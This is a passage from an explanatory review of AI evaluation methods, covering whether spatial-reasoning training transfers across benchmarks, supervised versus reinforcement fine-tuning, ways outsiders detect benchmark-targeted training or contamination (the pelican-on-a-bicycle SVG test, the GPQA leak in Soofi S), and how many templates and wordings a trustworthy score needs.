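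They also argue that the skills carry over mainly to outside tests with a similar structure, especially SPACE and OmniSpatial, which involve changes of viewpoint. SpaceOm, the second model they trained, fits this claim well, gaining 5.4 and 6.4 points on those two tests and at most 2.7 on the other three. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fits it less well, gaining 4.0 points on SAT and only 3.5 on SPACE.

Training data can also resemble the tests. *Spatial-Interactor* (2026) describes a model whose average over four benchmarks rose from 35.1 to 56.0 after training on a mixture drawn from several of the same benchmark families. Adding new data about movement and changes of viewpoint raised it to 58.4. The first 20.9 points come mostly from training on the test task, so the additional 2.4 points are better evidence of transfer.

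Training on varied examples may help gains carry over, but the evidence often doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of similarity to the test. *OmniSpatial* (2025) reports that 6,900 varied, hand-made examples raised a model's average score by 7.82 points, while 200,000 template-made examples in the style of VSI-Bench raised it by only 1.29. However, the hand-made examples come from OmniSpatial's own training set, so they had the advantage of resembling the test. Scoring both models on a third benchmark would be fairer. The hand-made examples do have some benefit on other tests, since adding them to another model's training in a separate experiment raised its VSI-Bench score from 41.68 to 43.68.

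Two other studies found broader gains. In *Uruqi* (2026), InternVL3-8B improved on three outside tests after training on synthetic scenes. It gained 5.1 points on VSI-Bench (from 42.1%), 5.3 on MMSI-Bench (from 27.8%), whose questions each involve several images, and 7.7 on a small version of MindCube (from 38.2%). *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on 50,000 examples about matching different views of a scene improved a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on nine of ten spatial benchmarks and all eight general ones. Most of the gain on these outside tests appeared within the first 10,000 examples. But on the study's own benchmark, the model's navigation success rose only from 8.1% to 11.8% at best, so better perception did not improve planning much.

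Training for navigation doesn't reliably help models answer spatial questions. In *Beyond Spatial Benchmarks* (2026), this training raised accuracy on Q-Spatial++ from 59.41% to 72.28%, lowered it on OmniSpatial from 43.18% to 41.42%, and left it almost unchanged on VSI-Bench. Q-Spatial++ has only 101 questions, so the largest change in the study is 13 more correct answers.

### Supervised training or reinforcement learning?

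Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a text word for word, so it teaches the style along with the content. In reinforcement learning, the model can keep its own way of writing as long as it gets the answer right. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to do less damage to other abilities, but the experiments so far don't isolate this effect.

Several of the studies use a method called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward R. The method then compares each reward with the others in the group:

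A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all four answers are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

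This may explain what happened when Li, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B both ways. They suspect the questions were too hard for the model to earn rewards consistently.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceCast-Bench | 34.0% | 65.7% | 37.7% |
| MindCube | 31.2% | 30.8% | 45.2% |
| SPARTQA | 28.8% | 34.8% | 26.4% |
| CLEVRER | 35.7% | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| VSI-Bench | 40.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% |
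| DSI-Bench | 37.3% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Average of six outside tests | 33.5% | 38.1% | 37.7% |

(The average includes MMSI-Bench, where the scores hardly changed.)

Reinforcement learning raised scores by only 3.7 points on SpaceCast-Bench itself, but its average gain on outside tests was 4.2 points, close to the 4.6 from supervised training. More than half of reinforcement learning's total outside gain came from MindCube, so the average is weak evidence that what the model learned was general. On the other five tests, the average gain was about 2.2 points with reinforcement learning and 5.6 with supervised training. MindCube is also the test on which the answer format made a large difference in the m2sv study.

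Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of reinforcement learning in *Metric-Bench*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to estimate an object's size or position from a photo, given the measurements of some other objects. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on their own test from 37.04 to 48.59. They then compared training methods on other benchmarks.

| Test | Untrained | Reinforcement | Supervised, then reinforcement | Supervised |
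|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSpatial (spatial questions for robots) | 53.14 | 55.14 | 45.14 | 40.86 |
| V* Bench (finding details in images) | 61.78 | 68.59 | 62.83 | 63.35 |
| BLINK (general visual perception) | 58.61 | 81.82 | 34.53 | 51.26 |

The 12-point loss on RoboSpatial after supervised training is large, but the supervised models learned from reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5, while the reinforcement model learned from its own. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the source of the reasoning. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers would help separate their effects. It is also hard to see why practice in estimating metres would add 23 points on BLINK, a general test of perception, or why the same practice would leave a model at 34.53 if supervised training came first. A change in how the models present their answers could explain both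 results.

In the m2sv study, reinforcement learning after supervised training reversed some of the losses from the supervised stage. Accuracy on MMStar fell from 60.4% to 57.4% after supervised training, then rose to 64.4% after reinforcement learning. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* also reports that training that included GRPO on synthetic scenes improved all four base models on two outside benchmarks, SpatialEval and MultihopSpatial. Results on CV-Bench and BLINK varied by model.

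Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, survey 28 sets of spatial training data and find conflicting results on this question. One project, SpaceR, did better with reinforcement learning than with supervised training from the same starting point. Another, ViGoRL, found that a model's reasoning was less tied to the image when it went through reinforcement learning without supervised training first. Mallahnezhad and colleagues recommend comparing the two methods only when the earlier training is the same. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning often does less harm to a model's other abilities, but it is much less clear that it teaches spatial skills that transfer better.

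### What good evidence of transfer requires

An outside test is weak evidence if it rewards the same habits as the training data. The model trained on SpatialChain shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that it takes other yes-or-no tests and is as accurate on "yes" questions and on "no" questions as it was at home. Its apparent transfer then depends on how often the answer is "yes":

| Share of "yes" answers in the outside test | Change in score after training |
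|---|---|
| 63% | +3.8 points |
| 50% | +0.3 points |
| 37% | −3.2 points |

All three rows describe the same model, but a reader who saw only the first test might conclude that its skill had transferred, and one who saw only the third might conclude that training had damaged it. Learning typical object sizes could mislead in a similar way, since the patterns that raised scores on VSI-Bench without any video would also help on another benchmark about furnished rooms.

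A convincing outside test therefore needs different pictures, wording, answer formats and answer frequencies. Researchers should also measure the blind score (the score without the pictures) on that test before and after training. If the blind score rises as much as the ordinary score, the gain may come from patterns that the two benchmarks share.

The choice of baseline also matters. Mallahnezhad and colleagues describe a useful control in the work on SPAR-7M, a large spatial training set. A model scored 2323 on the general benchmark MME before training on SPAR-7M and 2163 after, a drop of 160 points. A matched control model scored 2186, so the spatial data seem to account for only 23 of those points.

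A failure to transfer needs equally careful checks. Researchers should check that the scoring program can read the answers, and test the model both with and without written reasoning. If its score recovers in another format, the model had the skill all along. They should also compare each trained model with the model it started from. Li, Su and colleagues tested six models with special spatial training on SpaceCast-Bench and found scores of 25.7% to 29.1%, close to the 25.9% expected from guessing. They conclude that existing spatial training doesn't transfer to their tasks, but without the scores of the six original models, it isn't clear what the training changed.

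Another of their experiments suggests that spatial specialist models may have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of input. When the researchers added a written description of the room's 3D layout to the question, general open-weight models gained 10.9 points on average, while the spatial specialists lost 3.3. The description made the spatial problem easier, so poor spatial reasoning is unlikely to explain the loss.

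Few studies meet these standards. Of the 28 in the survey, 20 checked whether the model had kept its general abilities, but only 10 used a main test that was independent of their method of making training data. Eight included another robustness check. In one of these, rewording the questions lowered the score only from 91.8 to 90.0, which suggests that the score depended little on the exact wording. Only SenseNova-SI included checks for shortcuts, such as removing the images.

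## Can an outsider tell whether a model was trained for a benchmark?

An outsider can sometimes tell that a model was trained for a benchmark because it scores much higher on the exact benchmark task than on similar tasks. But training on a broader range of tasks leaves no such gap, and a strange pattern of scores usually has more than one possible explanation. Searching the training data is far more conclusive, though few developers publish theirs.

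### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose it partly because very few such files were likely to exist, so a model could not have learned the drawing from examples.

After the joke became famous, readers began to ask whether AI companies were training for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that they would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, Willison would ask it for various other creatures on other vehicles, and notably worse drawings would reveal the training. Anyone can run the same test. Willison also pointed out that even the best pelicans of the time looked awful, and quoted OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin as saying "we do not hill climb on svg art". This denial covers only one company,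 and bad drawings don't rule out unsuccessful training.

In April 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B small enough to run on a laptop drew a better pelican for Willison than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the same day. He was slightly suspicious, so he used up a secret backup prompt, a flamingo riding a unicycle (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*). He preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly because he liked a comment in its SVG code, "Sunglasses on flamingo!"

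This is weak evidence against narrow training. A flamingo is another large bird, and a unicycle also has pedals and a spoked wheel, so practice on pelicans and bicycles might have helped with both. Each model also drew only one flamingo.

### Castillo's grid

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested the idea much more thoroughly in July 2026. The prompts combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models, each from a different lab, drew every combination three times:

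8 × 6 × 7 × 3 = 1,008 drawings

Three of the models were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max), and the other four were Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, and the drawing's score was the average of the three ratings.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. These rankings are weak evidence about training, because some things are harder to draw than others. A model trained heavily on pelicans riding bicycles could still be better at drawing cats on skateboards. A bicycle needs two matching wheels, handlebars, pedals and a frame that reaches both axles, and the judge found a missing or disconnected part in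 two thirds of the bicycle drawings.

The solution is to compare each lab with the others on the same prompts. For every combination, subtract the average score of all seven labs from the score of the lab in question. What remains is that lab's lead, and the difficulty of the combination drops out because every lab faced it. Here are invented leads for one lab:

| Lead over the average lab | Other vehicles | Bicycle |
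|---|---|---|
| Other animals | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pelican | 0.6 | 0.9 |

This lab is generally good, with a lead of 0.4 on ordinary prompts. It has an extra 0.2 on pelicans (0.6 − 0.4) and an extra 0.1 on bicycles (0.5 − 0.4). If nothing else were going on, its lead on the pelican riding a bicycle would be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. The actual lead is 0.9, so 0.2 points belong to that exact combination:

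0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2

Castillo used a regression to estimate all these quantities together from the 1,008 scores. For each lab, it estimates a pelican effect, a bicycle effect and an effect for the exact combination, making 21 effects in all.

| Effect | Estimates, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans | −0.11 to +0.14 | 0.25 or higher for every lab |
| Bicycles | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.11 for Grok, 0.022 for Gemini |
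| Pelican on a bicycle | At most +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 for GLM |

A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect is zero. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as significant, and only Gemini's bicycles meet that standard. But with 21 tests, chance alone should produce about one such result (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). If the tests were independent, the probability that at least one of them would give 0.022 or less by chance is:

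1 − (1 − 0.022)^21 = 37%

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual p-value threshold by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below about 0.002. Castillo therefore concludes that there is little evidence of training for the pelican, at least of an obvious kind. Willison praised the test as far more diligent than earlier random spot checks.

"Little evidence" is the right wording because the estimates are imprecise. Castillo's 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average. The score averages three ratings, so a boost of 0.6 could come from a 1.8-point rise in the rating for the pelican alone, for example from 3 to nearly 5. The test could therefore miss an improvement that most people would call big.

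The intervals vary in width. Gemini's estimate of 0.27, with a p-value of 0.022, implies an interval of about 0.23 either way. The average of 0.6 probably describes the effects for the exact combination, where each lab contributed only three drawings. The grid is therefore better at detecting a lab that trained its model on bicycles in general than one that trained only on the famous prompt.

### Do the drawings look memorised?

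Castillo also looked for signs that the models had memorised a scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, and no other combination is unanimous. That sounds suspicious, but 81% of all the drawings with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans face right too. Herons on bicycles did so in 19 of 21 drawings. If the true rate for pelicans on bicycles were 90%, about the same as for those herons, all 21 would face right 11% of the time:

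0.9^21 = 11%

One unanimous result is not surprising in a grid of 48 combinations. The direction also has an ordinary explanation, since photographs of bicycles usually show the right-hand side, where the chain is.

If a model has memorised a scene, its drawings of that scene should also repeat the same objects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed the objects in every drawing, and the pelicans on bicycles were no more repetitive than other combinations. Every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the drawings of cats on bicycles included a basket, although neither combination is a famous benchmark.

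### What the grid can't detect

The regression measures each lab against the average lab, so it can't detect a boost that all the labs share. Suppose that training on the famous prompt adds 0.7 points to a lab's drawings of it and changes nothing else. The estimated effect then depends on how many of the seven labs did the same:

| Labs that trained | Estimate for those labs | Estimate for the other labs |
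|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | none left |

If all seven trained equally on the pelican on a bicycle, it would look like an easier combination than it is. Its rank of 42nd makes a very large shared boost less likely, but nobody can rule out a moderate one without knowing how hard the drawing is for a model that hasn't trained on it. The test is famous, and discussions and drawings of pelicans on bicycles are all over the web, so every lab may have collected them without trying to.

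The grid also cannot detect training on SVG drawing in general. A lab that practised hundreds of subjects would improve in all 48 combinations, and in the regression it would look like a generally good lab. Castillo calls this practice "SVGmaxxing" and names Google as a company that does it openly. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it advertised better SVG animation. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes a promotional video from Jeff Dean, who leads Google's work on Gemini, that shows a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Testing other creatures, as Willison has threatened to do, would not reveal this kind of training, because the model can draw those as well.

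It is debatable whether anyone should want to detect this, since a model that can draw a giraffe in a car has learned something useful. But people had also been treating the pelican as a sign of a model's overall quality. Willison noticed that, for well over a year, models that drew better pelicans also tended to be more useful. That link broke when the laptop model beat Opus 4.7, because Willison doubted that the smaller model was more capable overall. Broad practice at SVG drawing could also break the link, even though the improvement in drawing would be real.

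Partial transfer causes a similar problem. If practice on pelicans also improves scores on herons and flamingos, the average of the comparison group rises too. A gain of 0.7 points on all three birds, with none on the other five animals, would raise the average of the seven comparison animals by 0.2 points. The lab's advantage on pelicans would then appear to be 0.5 points instead of 0.7. With complete transfer to all the animals, it would disappear. The grid therefore measures the part of a gain that is limited to pelicans or bicycles, not whether a lab practised them.

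The vehicles used for comparison can also distort the result. Castillo regretted writing "plane" instead of "airplane", because some models drew the animal standing on a flat surface. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite detected no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings. If this error were equally common across labs, it would cancel out. But if it lowered one lab's plane scores by a point, that lab's average over the five vehicles other than the bicycle would fall by 0.2, and its bicycles would appear 0.2 points better by comparison, which is most of the size of Gemini's bicycle effect. Repeating the regression without the planes would show whether they contributed to that effect.

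Using a single judge is also a weakness, mainly because the judge may not be able to tell a good pelican from a passable one. It would then give both the same rating and hide a real improvement. Bias toward a model from the judge's own family is less of a concern. If GPT-5.6 Luna prefers the style of GPT-5.6 Terra, it will presumably score all of Terra's drawings higher, and the comparison removes an advantage that applies equally to every drawing. Castillo did not check how consistently the judge rated the same drawing twice. Having people rate a sample of the pelicans and bicycles would help show whether the judge can detect important differences.

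### GPT-4.5 and the road

A strange pattern of right and wrong answers can also suggest that a model was trained on a benchmark. On the cardinal-directions benchmark, GPT-4.5 answered all 4,800 questions from five templates correctly and all 960 questions about the road incorrectly. Cohn and Blackwell call this suspicious and wonder whether OpenAI trained the model on their benchmark. The timing makes this possible, since they introduced the questions in 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025.

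But if GPT-4.5 had learned the benchmark's answers, it should have done well on the road template too. The answer key covers all six templates, and anyone who copied the questions would have had little reason to leave one out. The table compares the main explanations.

| Explanation | Other five templates | Road |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained the model on the whole benchmark, with its answers | Right | Right |
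| OpenAI trained it on similar questions, but none about roads | Mostly right | Hard to predict |
| The model has the skill but takes the road question to be about the road's course | Right | Directions along the road |
| What GPT-4.5 did | All right | 91% directions along the road, the rest replies such as "north-south" |

The wrong answers fit the third explanation best. For a walker on the south side of an east-west road, the correct answer is north, but GPT-4.5 would say east or west, which would make sense if the question were which way the road goes. Random guessing would produce one of those two directions only a quarter of the time. The remaining 9% of the replies are even stronger evidence, because they were answers like "north-south", which is a natural way to describe the course of a road but not one of the eight compass directions the instructions allowed.

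A model trained on the benchmark would have learned which meaning its designers intended. The StepGame model SynSup similarly learned to repeat mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4.5 did nearly the opposite, going against the key on every road question.

Cohn and Blackwell doubt that the wording fully explains the result, and they also consider such an all-or-nothing result statistically unlikely. Other models answered some of the road questions correctly (55% for o1 and 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo), so the wording does not force the wrong reading. However, a model will score zero if it always picks the wrong reading, and somewhere in between if it switches between the two.

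The all-or-nothing pattern is also less improbable than the number of questions suggests. With 60 wordings of each problem, the 4,800 correct answers cover only 80 distinct problems, and the 960 wrong answers cover 16. A model that ignores the irrelevant words needs to solve 80 easy problems and to misread one sentence pattern consistently. Nor was GPT-4.5 alone in finding the other templates easy. From o1's overall accuracy of 92% and its 55% on the road, its average on the other five works out at about 99%:

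(6 × 0.92 − 0.55) / 5 = 0.99

Cohn and Blackwell repeat their suspicion when they note that GPT-4.5 was the only model that didn't do better on the four main directions than on the diagonals. This observation adds no new evidence, because a model that gets everything right on five templates and everything wrong on the sixth must score 83.3% on each direction if every direction occurs equally often.

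This evidence does not rule out that OpenAI trained on the benchmark or on something similar. For example, a training set could have contained the questions with answers from another model that misread the road template. GPT-4.5 also, unusually, scored perfectly on five templates without the long working that o1 does before it answers. Its median reply time was 0.9 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for o1.

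An outsider could learn more from two small experiments than from the existing scores. The first is to ask where the road is "from you", which is close to a correction that Cohn and Blackwell propose. If GPT-4.5 then got the road questions right, the original wording would be the most likely cause of its errors. The second is to write new templates, such as one about a walker on a river bank. A model whose scores came only from training on the old templates should do worse on the new ones.

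### Reworded test questions in open training data

An outsider with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. The clearest recent case involves GPQA, a science benchmark. In July 2026, a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, a German and English language model, and published much of its training data. Members of the public who looked through the data found reworded GPQA questions, including some from the GPQA-Diamond subset, in English and machine-translated German.

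The developers checked the finding and confirmed it. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain that they built a dataset called QA-base by paraphrasing the training questions of 25 benchmarks, to train the model on the formats. Their program selected material labelled "train". GPQA has no training questions, but its entire test set is published as a single part with that label by default, so the program included it. They accept that checking this was their responsibility.

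A full audit found the same error with three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. The developers had not reported results on any of these, so contaminating them gave no advantage in the published comparison. This supports their account that the mistake was accidental. The developers did deliberately train the model on other benchmarks' training questions, which is task training rather than contamination.

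They had seen no sign of the contamination in the scores during training. In the last main stage, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. This 11.1-point gain fell between the model's gains over the same period on the programming test HumanEval (18.3 points) and on MMLU-STEM, which tests knowledge of science and mathematics (9.0 points). QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for that stage. Droste and colleagues conclude that small amounts of reworded test questions can produce a slow rise that looks just like real progress.

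Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, might have raised suspicion earlier. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) includes the GPQA-Diamond lead that the consortium originally reported for Soofi S before withdrawing the scores.

| Benchmark | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Lead of Soofi S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-STEM | 75.9 | 74.8 | +1.1 |
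| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 51.4 | 51.6 | −0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.6 | 89.4 | +1.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | +9.6 |

The average lead on the three related tests is 0.7 points, and the lead on GPQA-Diamond was 8.9 points larger. Castillo used the same kind of contrast, but with animals instead of benchmarks. This contrast alone would not have proved contamination, because Soofi S also led by 15.4 points on Minerva 500, a mathematics test that nobody has found in its training data. A large lead on one benchmark is a good reason to search the training data, but it is the reworded questions that prove contamination.

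Finding GPQA questions in the training data does not show how many points they added. Some of the rise from 32.3% to 43.4% may reflect better knowledge of science. To measure the questions' effect, the developers would have to repeat that stage of training without them and compare the results. Instead, they removed GPQA from their evaluation, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and released a corrected version of QA-base.

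Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, one of the project's participants, sees the incident as evidence that openness works, since outsiders found the problem only because they could read the data. This is fair, although someone still had to choose to look. The Decoder also reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's other results on test questions it had kept private. That is reassuring, but a check by an organisation outside the consortium would be stronger evidence.

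The developers now check every data source against a list of genuine training sets, which directly addresses the cause of the mistake. They also search the final mixture for word sequences that occur in the tests. This search works well for exact copies, but it could easily miss questions like the ones that caused the mistake, because those had new wording and some were in another language.

Finding training material that resembles a test without copying it requires a different kind of search. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes such a search on Olmo 3, another model with open training data. It found material that works much like practice questions for major reasoning benchmarks. The study also ran fine-tuning experiments, because similar wording alone doesn't show that a training text raises the score.

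## How many templates does a trustworthy score need?

A score meant to describe a skill usually needs dozens of prompt families. Thousands of questions from six templates give a precise average for those six, but how the model would do on a seventh remains very uncertain. Varying the wording of each question matters less, and a handful of versions is normally enough as long as the scoring program recognises the right answer in whatever form the model gives it.

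### Why 5,760 questions can count as six

Researchers usually express the uncertainty of a score as a standard error, which is roughly how far the score would typically move if they repeated the test with new questions. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Questions from the same template aren't independent. A model that misunderstands "In which direction is the road?" will probably do so whether the traveller is walking or unicycling, so after the first few road questions the other 950 or so add little information.

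A better calculation treats the test as a sample of templates, each with its own sample of questions. For T templates with m questions each:

Variance of the mean score = (between-template variance)/T + (within-template variance)/(T × m)

The variance of the score has a between-template part, which comes from differences in the model's accuracy from one template to another, and a within-template part, which comes from differences among single answers inside a template. The standard error is the square root of their sum. Adding questions to the existing templates shrinks only the within-template part, and shrinking the between-template part requires more templates.

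Suppose a model gets everything right on five of the templates in the cardinal-directions benchmark and everything wrong on the sixth, as GPT-4.5 did. Its score is 83.3%. With all 5,760 questions treated as independent, the standard error is:

√(0.833 × 0.167 / 5,760) = 0.005, or 0.5 points

But the answers inside each template are all alike, so the within-template variance is zero. The six template scores are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which have a standard deviation of 0.408:

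0.408 / √6 = 0.167, or 16.7 points

The second figure is 34 times the first. The 5,760 answers provide about as much evidence about other templates as six tries with five successes would. The exact 95% confidence interval for five successes in six tries is 36% to 99.6%.

This problem also affects comparisons between models. Cohn and Blackwell measured 92% for o1, 8.7 points ahead of GPT-4.5. If the questions were independent, this lead would be about 14 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. But the lead comes entirely from the road template. If we treat the templates as the sample and assume that o1 did equally well on the other five, the lead has a standard error of about 9.3 points, so it would not be surprising if GPT-4.5 scored higher on new templates.

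The next table shows the benefit of using more templates, assuming that accuracy averages 70% and varies between templates with a standard deviation of 20 points. The within-template variance is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2² = 0.17.

| Templates | Questions per template | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 8.3 points |
| 6 | 960 | 5,760 | 8.2 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 3.1 points |
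| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.9 points |

One run of o1 on the full benchmark cost $458. At that rate, 600 questions from 60 templates would cost about $48 and give a much better estimate. Most of the effort would go into writing the 60 templates and checking that each has the right answer key.

Other benchmarks have the same problem in a milder form. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. (For the example above, Miller's formula gives 15.2 points instead of 16.7 because it omits a correction that matters only for small samples.) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)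 handles paraphrases similarly, by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

All these formulas assume a random sample, but Cohn and Blackwell picked the six templates by hand after informal trials in which GPT models had answered such questions inaccurately. A model's average on them may well be lower than its average on shore, park and road questions in general. The lake and the island also appear twice each, so the six templates cover only four settings. The 16.7 points are therefore a rough guide to how little six templates can establish, and they don't include any bias from the way the templates were picked.

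### Comparing seen and unseen families

To find out whether a model has learned more than its training templates, researchers can compare its average on families it trained on with its average on families it didn't. Suppose that family scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the researchers want to detect a gap of 10 points. They accept a 5% risk of finding a gap where there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (this chance is the power of the test). The number of families needed on each side is:

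2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² = 62.7, so 63

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two sides together need 126 families, far more than most template-made benchmarks have. With six families on each side, the same test could reliably detect only gaps of about 32 points or more.

Even a standard deviation of 20 points may be too low an estimate. When Andreakis and colleagues held out three templates at once, their model scored 94%, 75% and 14%, a standard deviation of 42 points. With that much variation, the comparison would need about 275 families on each side. Three scores give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, but large differences are to be expected when a model has a rule that is right for some families and wrong for others.

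Matched pairs reduce the number. The researchers write families in pairs of similar difficulty, toss a coin to decide which one in each pair goes into training, and then look at the difference within each pair. If both families in a pair are hard, their difficulty largely cancels out. With a correlation of r between the scores of paired families, the number of pairs is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² × (1 − r) / 10²

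| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed | Families in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 26 |

Choosing the training families by coin toss is important. If they were just the ones published first, they might also be easier, and the gap would then have nothing to do with training.

A family can serve as its own match if researchers train two copies of the model, one with the first family of each pair and the other with the second. Each family is then seen by one copy and new to the other, so its difficulty cancels out. This requires a second training run, and chance differences between the two runs add to the error. It also works only for people who control the training. An outsider testing a commercial model can pair each published template with a newly written one, but can't randomly choose which of the two goes into training.

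### Rewording a question and changing its family

A new template may only reword an old one, or it may call for a different inference. If the model has the skill, its scores should hardly vary between rewordings (the property called substitutivity above), so researchers can treat any variation as noise and average it out. Variation between families that call for different inferences may be part of what researchers want to measure, since a model can really be better at questions about lakes than at questions about islands.

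Research on prompt sensitivity mostly covers rewording or even smaller changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Format also affected model rankings. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time.

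Those models are old, but newer ones are also sensitive to such changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks without changing their meaning. The table shows how many points each of four of the models tested lost on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
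|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos consistently lowered scores, but only one of the eight models tested, GPT-5, lost more than 1.2 points when the questions were paraphrased. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

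They also split the variation in right and wrong answers between the question and its form. Form accounted for about half of the variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so randomness between runs counts as sensitivity to form.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models twelve templates on each of six benchmarks. When they scored Gemma 2 on the science test ARC-Challenge by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether its written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a carefully built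 scoring program gave results as stable as the judge's, so a judge model isn't essential.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found that wording had little effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and all the terms involving the prompt explained only 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it changed the required answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the system cut them off. Including this wording and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

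Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation on MMLU to the form of the prompt, but they looked at single answers, while Messing's 2.7% refers to the variance of the average score. Averaging can reduce the wording's share. Suppose that half of the variation in single answers comes from the question and half from how each question interacts with each wording. In an average over 200 questions in four wordings each, the first part shrinks by a factor of 200 and the second by a factor of 800, so the wording's share falls from 50% to 20%. The two studies also tested different changes, since Messing's prompts had no typos or stray quotation marks.

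The human checks by Hua and colleagues fit this explanation. People read the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the twelve templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, the figure was 48%. Yet average scores barely moved, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Wording therefore matters less for a benchmark average than for any particular answer.

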